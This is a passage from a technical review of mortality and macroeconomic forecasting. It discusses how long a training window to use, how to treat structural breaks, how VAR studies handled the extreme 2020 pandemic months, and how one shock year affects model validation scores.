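| Smoothed surface, more weight on recent years | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Starting the training data in 1970 improved the ten-year forecasts of both equal-weight models, and the paper suggests a break in the 1970s as a possible reason. At three years it helped only one of them. The models that give recent years more weight did better at both horizons with either start date, so down-weighting old data seems to have made the choice of start year less important. However, each number comes from one forecast origin, and the smoothed surface differs from the polynomial one in more than its treatment of old data.

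### Evidence for longer histories

In *A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework* (2016), fitting to data from 1835–1990 gave clearly better forecasts than fitting to data from 1950–1990. The paper warns that leaving out important historical events can make trend and volatility harder to estimate. This result contradicts the case for starting in 1950, but it comes from a single comparison and a different kind of model.

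Training windows can also be too short. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) compares three models of seasonal death rates. Fitting them to ten years of data instead of five improved the forecasts and changed which model did best. For most countries, a forecaster who chose a model using five years of data and then refitted it to ten would have picked the wrong one.

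The benefit of a recent window also depends on whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down. *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) shows Lee-Carter forecasts of life expectancy for 60-year-old American men from four successive 30-year windows, the first ending in 1980 and the last in 2010. Each later window gave a higher forecast because improvement had been speeding up. Shorter, recent windows do well under those conditions, which also held in most of the tests described here.

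### How far the case against old data reaches

The finding that a 50-year training window forecasts worse than a 40-year one rests on one country and one break, even with the 80 simulated data sets. Other studies give it wider support. Short windows did better across ten countries in the test by Booth and colleagues, and the 2017 test in *Demography* found start dates after 1960 for most populations.

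But most of this support concerns the same episode. Mortality decline changed in many rich countries between the 1960s and the 1980s, and studies of Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain all detect a break in or near that period. The fact that twenty populations changed course at around the same time is strong evidence that forecasters should be wary of earlier data, but much weaker evidence that about thirty years is generally the right window length, because the next break may come at a different date and go in the other direction.

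The literature therefore gives the pension fund little reason to shorten its history. The fund's data begin in 1979, after the best-documented change. The more recent breaks could hurt it, but there is little evidence on them.

The choice of training window makes a large difference to forecasts of American life expectancy. According to Liu and Zhou, life expectancy at age 35 rose by 0.12 years per year over 2000–2019 but by only 0.03 over 2010–2019, which implies about 0.20 a year in the first decade. Extending the 2000–2019 average for ten years adds 1.2 years of life, while extending the 2010–2019 average adds 0.3. Liu and Zhou's model, fitted to data up to 2023 with a pandemic effect that fades, projects gains of 0.10 a year until 2030 and about 0.06 after that.

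Recent results don't suggest that a better model removes the problem. In *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026), Lee-Carter had the lowest average error of four methods on 9,507 test points for life expectancy, but a substantial negative bias. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) fits a model to French regions for 1990–2019 and forecasts the next five years using observed temperatures and influenza activity. Among women aged 70 to 74, death rates still fell outside the 95% intervals after 2022. A forecaster looking at those years has to decide whether the old trend is returning slowly or has ended, and a training window that starts in 2010 gives the pandemic and its aftermath far more influence than one that starts in 1979.

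## Temporary shocks such as the pandemic years

Old data can mislead a forecaster, but so can recent data. Suppose the death rate was 10.2 in 2019 and 11.2 in 2020, and the pension fund has to forecast 2030. The drift from 1979 to 2019 was −0.0675 a year. The right forecast depends on what happened in 2020:

| Reading of the 2020 jump | Starting point | Yearly drift | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
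| An ordinary year | 11.2 | −0.041 | 10.79 |
| A shock that passes | trend from 10.2 in 2019 | −0.0675 | 9.46 |
| A lasting rise in the level | 11.2 | −0.0675 | 10.53 |

In an ordinary fit, the extreme year flattens the drift, raises the estimated yearly noise from 0.16 to about 0.23, and sets the starting point. If the shock passes, its forecast is 1.33 too high, and 1.07 of that comes from the starting point, so leaving 2020 out of the estimation doesn't fix most of the error. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, make the same point about autoregressions, which build every forecast on the latest value.

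At the end of 2020, a forecaster can't tell from the data whether to discount the years before the jump, as after a lasting break, or to discount the jump itself as a temporary shock.

### Leaving out the extreme months

Macroeconomists faced this problem with vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict several series together from recent values of all of them. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. A VAR with a constant noise level can fit a month like that only by distorting its coefficients or inflating its noise estimate.

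In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) kept their existing model of eleven US series and ended the estimation sample in January 2020. They published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not adjust the method in hindsight.

The first forecasts were poor. In April the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. In May, once the data included the April collapse, the model predicted that GDP would still be 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level at the end of 2021. GDP returned to its late-2019 level well before then. The coefficients were estimated without pandemic data, but the forecast started from the bottom of the collapse, and the coefficients reflected past recessions, in which large shocks faded slowly. Including the pandemic months in the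 estimation made the May forecast worse, with GDP predicted to be more than 40% down by the end of 2020.

Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that, an approach they still call promising in the journal version (Schorfheide and Song, 2024). From July 2020 on, their forecasts were about as good as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared forecasts with outcomes on charts instead of computing scores, because seventeen forecast origins were too few.

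*Pandemic Priors* gives each extreme month its own constant, and a prior determines how much of the month's movement that constant can absorb. If it absorbs everything, the result is the same as dropping the month. In the paper's empirical exercise, the best setting discounted most but not all of the signal from the pandemic months.

### Modelling the jump in volatility

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but allow their shocks to be larger:

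$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ holds all the series in month $t$, $C$ and the $B$s are coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise. The scale factor $s_t$ is 1 until February 2020. It has a separate value for each of March, April and May, and then decays towards 1:

$$s_{\text{May}+j} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^{\,j}$$

Dividing the equation by $s_t$ gives errors of ordinary size, so the usual estimation methods work on the rescaled data. Each month's weight is then proportional to $1/s_t^2$. The estimates of $s_t$ peaked at around 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April 2020 had about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month, which is nearly the same as dropping it. Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the three months gave coefficients very similar to those from rescaling, whereas treating them as ordinary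 data gave explosive, meaningless results.

If the forecaster drops the pandemic months, the forecasts assume shocks as small as those in 2019, whereas under Lenza and Primiceri's model shocks stay large. Their prior for $\rho$ is centred near 0.8, which means that shocks would still be about five times their normal size in December 2020 and 2.3 times in May 2021. They first concluded that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it "may" do so.

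The data available in 2020 ended in May, so the assumed decay came entirely from the prior. Schorfheide and Song later applied the method to their own model with data up to 2021. Its central forecasts were similar to those from dropping the months, but its intervals were much wider, unreasonably so for GDP, because the estimated decay was too slow.

Carriero and colleagues split volatility into a lasting part and a temporary part, so they don't have to choose a decay in advance. The lasting part changes gradually. The temporary part multiplies a series' shocks by a factor that is 1 in most months and between 2 and 20 in a few. Their preferred version also allows frequent small outliers. For US payroll growth in April 2020, estimated volatility was about 60 in a model with only lasting changes, and it was forecast to stay there. In the preferred version it was about 90, but the lasting part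 was only about 12.

They scored each model's one-month forecasts of sixteen US series. The table shows total log scores relative to the model that allows only lasting changes in volatility, so positive numbers are better. The column for March–June 2020 is the difference between two of their published totals.

| Model | Forecasts made 1975 – February 2021 | Of which March–June 2020 | Of which July 2020 – February 2021 |
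|---|---|---|---|
| Adds large passing outliers | 335 | 234 | −1 |
| Adds large and small outliers (preferred) | 244 | 222 | 3 |
| Treats extreme values as missing | −783 | −673 | −66 |
| Constant volatility | −9,200 | −7,550 | −618 |

The third row supports Lenza and Primiceri's objection. A model that treats extreme values as missing doesn't allow for more of them, and its log score was poor even in the eight months after June 2020. This is only an approximate test of Schorfheide and Song's method, because a statistical rule picked the values to remove and the model's volatility also varied over time.

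### Forecasts after the shock had passed

*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compares 19 VARs of ten quarterly US series. Every forecast started from the end of 2020 or later, and the data ran to the third quarter of 2025, so the extreme quarters affected the models only through the training data. The table shows five of the models. The scaled error is the average absolute error relative to a simple benchmark, and lower is better.

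| Model group | Treatment of large shocks | Log score, one quarter ahead | Log score, one year ahead | Scaled error, one quarter ahead | Scaled error, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | −15.94 | −17.80 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| First | Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | −16.19 | −18.76 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Second | None | −15.08 | −18.23 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Second | Fat-tailed errors | −14.11 | −17.21 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
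| Second | Volatility that changes over time | −13.21 | −17.11 | 0.95 | 1.39 |

Lenza and Primiceri's scaling did no better than leaving the pandemic quarters untreated, and one year ahead it did worse on both measures. Intervals that stayed too wide would explain the log scores, though Shang and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Models that allow for large shocks at any time did better than the untreated model in the same group. The comparison covers fewer than twenty quarters. It also doesn't test Schorfheide and Song's recommendation, because it doesn't include a model that drops the extreme quarters.

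The European Central Bank has also replaced its constant-volatility models with ones that have changing volatility and an adjustment for outliers (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025, *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*). From early 2022 to mid-2025, the new models had lower absolute errors overall and better forecast distributions at every horizon. The bank also changed the input data and the equations, so the change in volatility may not be the main reason for the improvement. Staff projections, which include judgement, were more accurate than either set of models.

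### One extreme year in the validation period

Suppose the fund compares two models that give the same central forecast every year, with a standard deviation of 0.16 in model A and 0.32 in model B. In nine validation years the forecasts miss by 0.16, which matches model A's standard deviation. In the tenth, an epidemic puts the death rate 1.0 above the forecast.

| Log score | Model A | Model B |
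|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary year | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Nine ordinary years | 3.72 | 0.86 |
| Epidemic year | −18.62 | −4.66 |
| All ten years | −14.89 | −3.80 |

Model A leads after nine years, but adding the epidemic year puts model B ahead. Pseudo-BMA gives A a weight of 0.95 without the epidemic year and practically zero with it. Stacking lowers A's weight from 1 to 0.63, because the mixture needs only enough of model B to cover the one bad year. This is a good reason to prefer stacking when the validation period may contain a shock.

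Shocks don't always change the weights. A simulated pandemic in French mortality data barely changed them because all the models had similar errors. The danger is greatest when the models' forecasts differ in how uncertain they are. In Carriero and colleagues' results, the model with only lasting volatility changes beat their preferred version by 42 points over the 276 months from 1985 to 2007. The four months from March to June 2020 put it 222 points behind.

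Point forecasts have the same problem. Siliverstovs (2021), in *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements*, compared a model that uses monthly indicators of euro area GDP with a simple historical average. From 2006 to 2019 the model's mean squared error was 61% lower overall but 33% higher in expansions, so its whole advantage came from two recessions. He recommends reporting accuracy for recessions and expansions separately. Separate results show when each model works well, but they don't predict whether a recession or an expansion comes next.

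A longer validation period reduces a shock's influence only slowly. In the example, model A would need 44 ordinary years to make up for the epidemic year.

A less sensitive score, such as the CRPS, helps more. Under the CRPS, about nine ordinary years would offset the epidemic year, so the two models score almost the same over the ten years. The median of the yearly log scores would ignore the epidemic and favour model A. But a score that ignores extreme outcomes rewards models for understating the risk of such outcomes.

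The forecaster can also leave the shock out of the scoring. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) excludes forecasts made between March and June 2020, and gives simplicity as the only reason. Its econometric models still made some large errors in the second half of 2020, so dropping only the worst months may not be enough. In the death-rate example, a forecast made from the epidemic year would be too high once the rate fell back, so the fund would have to exclude that forecast too.

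Not every comparison needs this treatment. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) splits forecasts for 50 financial assets at March 2020 and finds that the models rank much the same before and after, with a few exceptions. The gaps between models were wider afterwards, though, so weights that depend on the size of those gaps could still change.

Whether to count the epidemic year depends on how often such years will occur. If the fund expects one per decade, model A is overconfident and the ten-year score is fair. If it expects one per century, the ten-year score exaggerates the risk tenfold. Ten validation years are too few to estimate how often epidemics occur, so the fund should look at a much longer record of them, even if that record is useless for estimating the drift.

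### Telling a break from a shock in real time

Early on, the most useful evidence about whether a shock is temporary comes from outside the series. In spring 2020, forecasters knew that the collapse had a specific cause and that governments would eventually lift the restrictions. The median professional forecast that spring was for a much faster recovery than Schorfheide and Song's model forecast in May and June, and it was much more accurate. But a temporary cause can have lasting effects, so knowing the cause isn't enough to tell whether the shock is temporary.

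If the 2020 jump in the death rate was a passing shock, the rate for 2021 should be about 10.1, and if it was a lasting rise, about 11.1. The yearly noise is only 0.16, so one more year of data would usually be enough to distinguish the two. A shock that fades over several years takes longer to recognize.

A change in the drift is far harder to detect. If the pandemic slowed the yearly improvement by 0.06, even a fund that knew the old drift exactly would need about 64 years of new data before the slowdown reached three standard errors.

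With many series, forecasters can also check whether the relationships between them have changed. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their models as data arrived from January 2020 to early 2021. Most coefficients barely moved in the models with changing volatility, but those in the constant-volatility model shifted more. They considered the period too short for a formal test. In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, Ng (2021) used pandemic indicators to remove the effect of Covid-19 from the data before estimating a VAR. According to Carriero and colleagues, Ng found that the economy responded to other shocks much as it had before. Both results point to a temporary shock rather than a lasting change, at least in the relationships between the series.

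Until the evidence arrives, the fund can treat the two readings as two models and combine them. With even odds, the forecast for 2030 is 9.99, and the disagreement between the readings widens the standard deviation from about 0.5 to 0.7. Once the 2021 rate is known, the fund can update the odds using the density each reading gave it. A rate near 10.1 would shift almost all the weight to the passing-shock reading.
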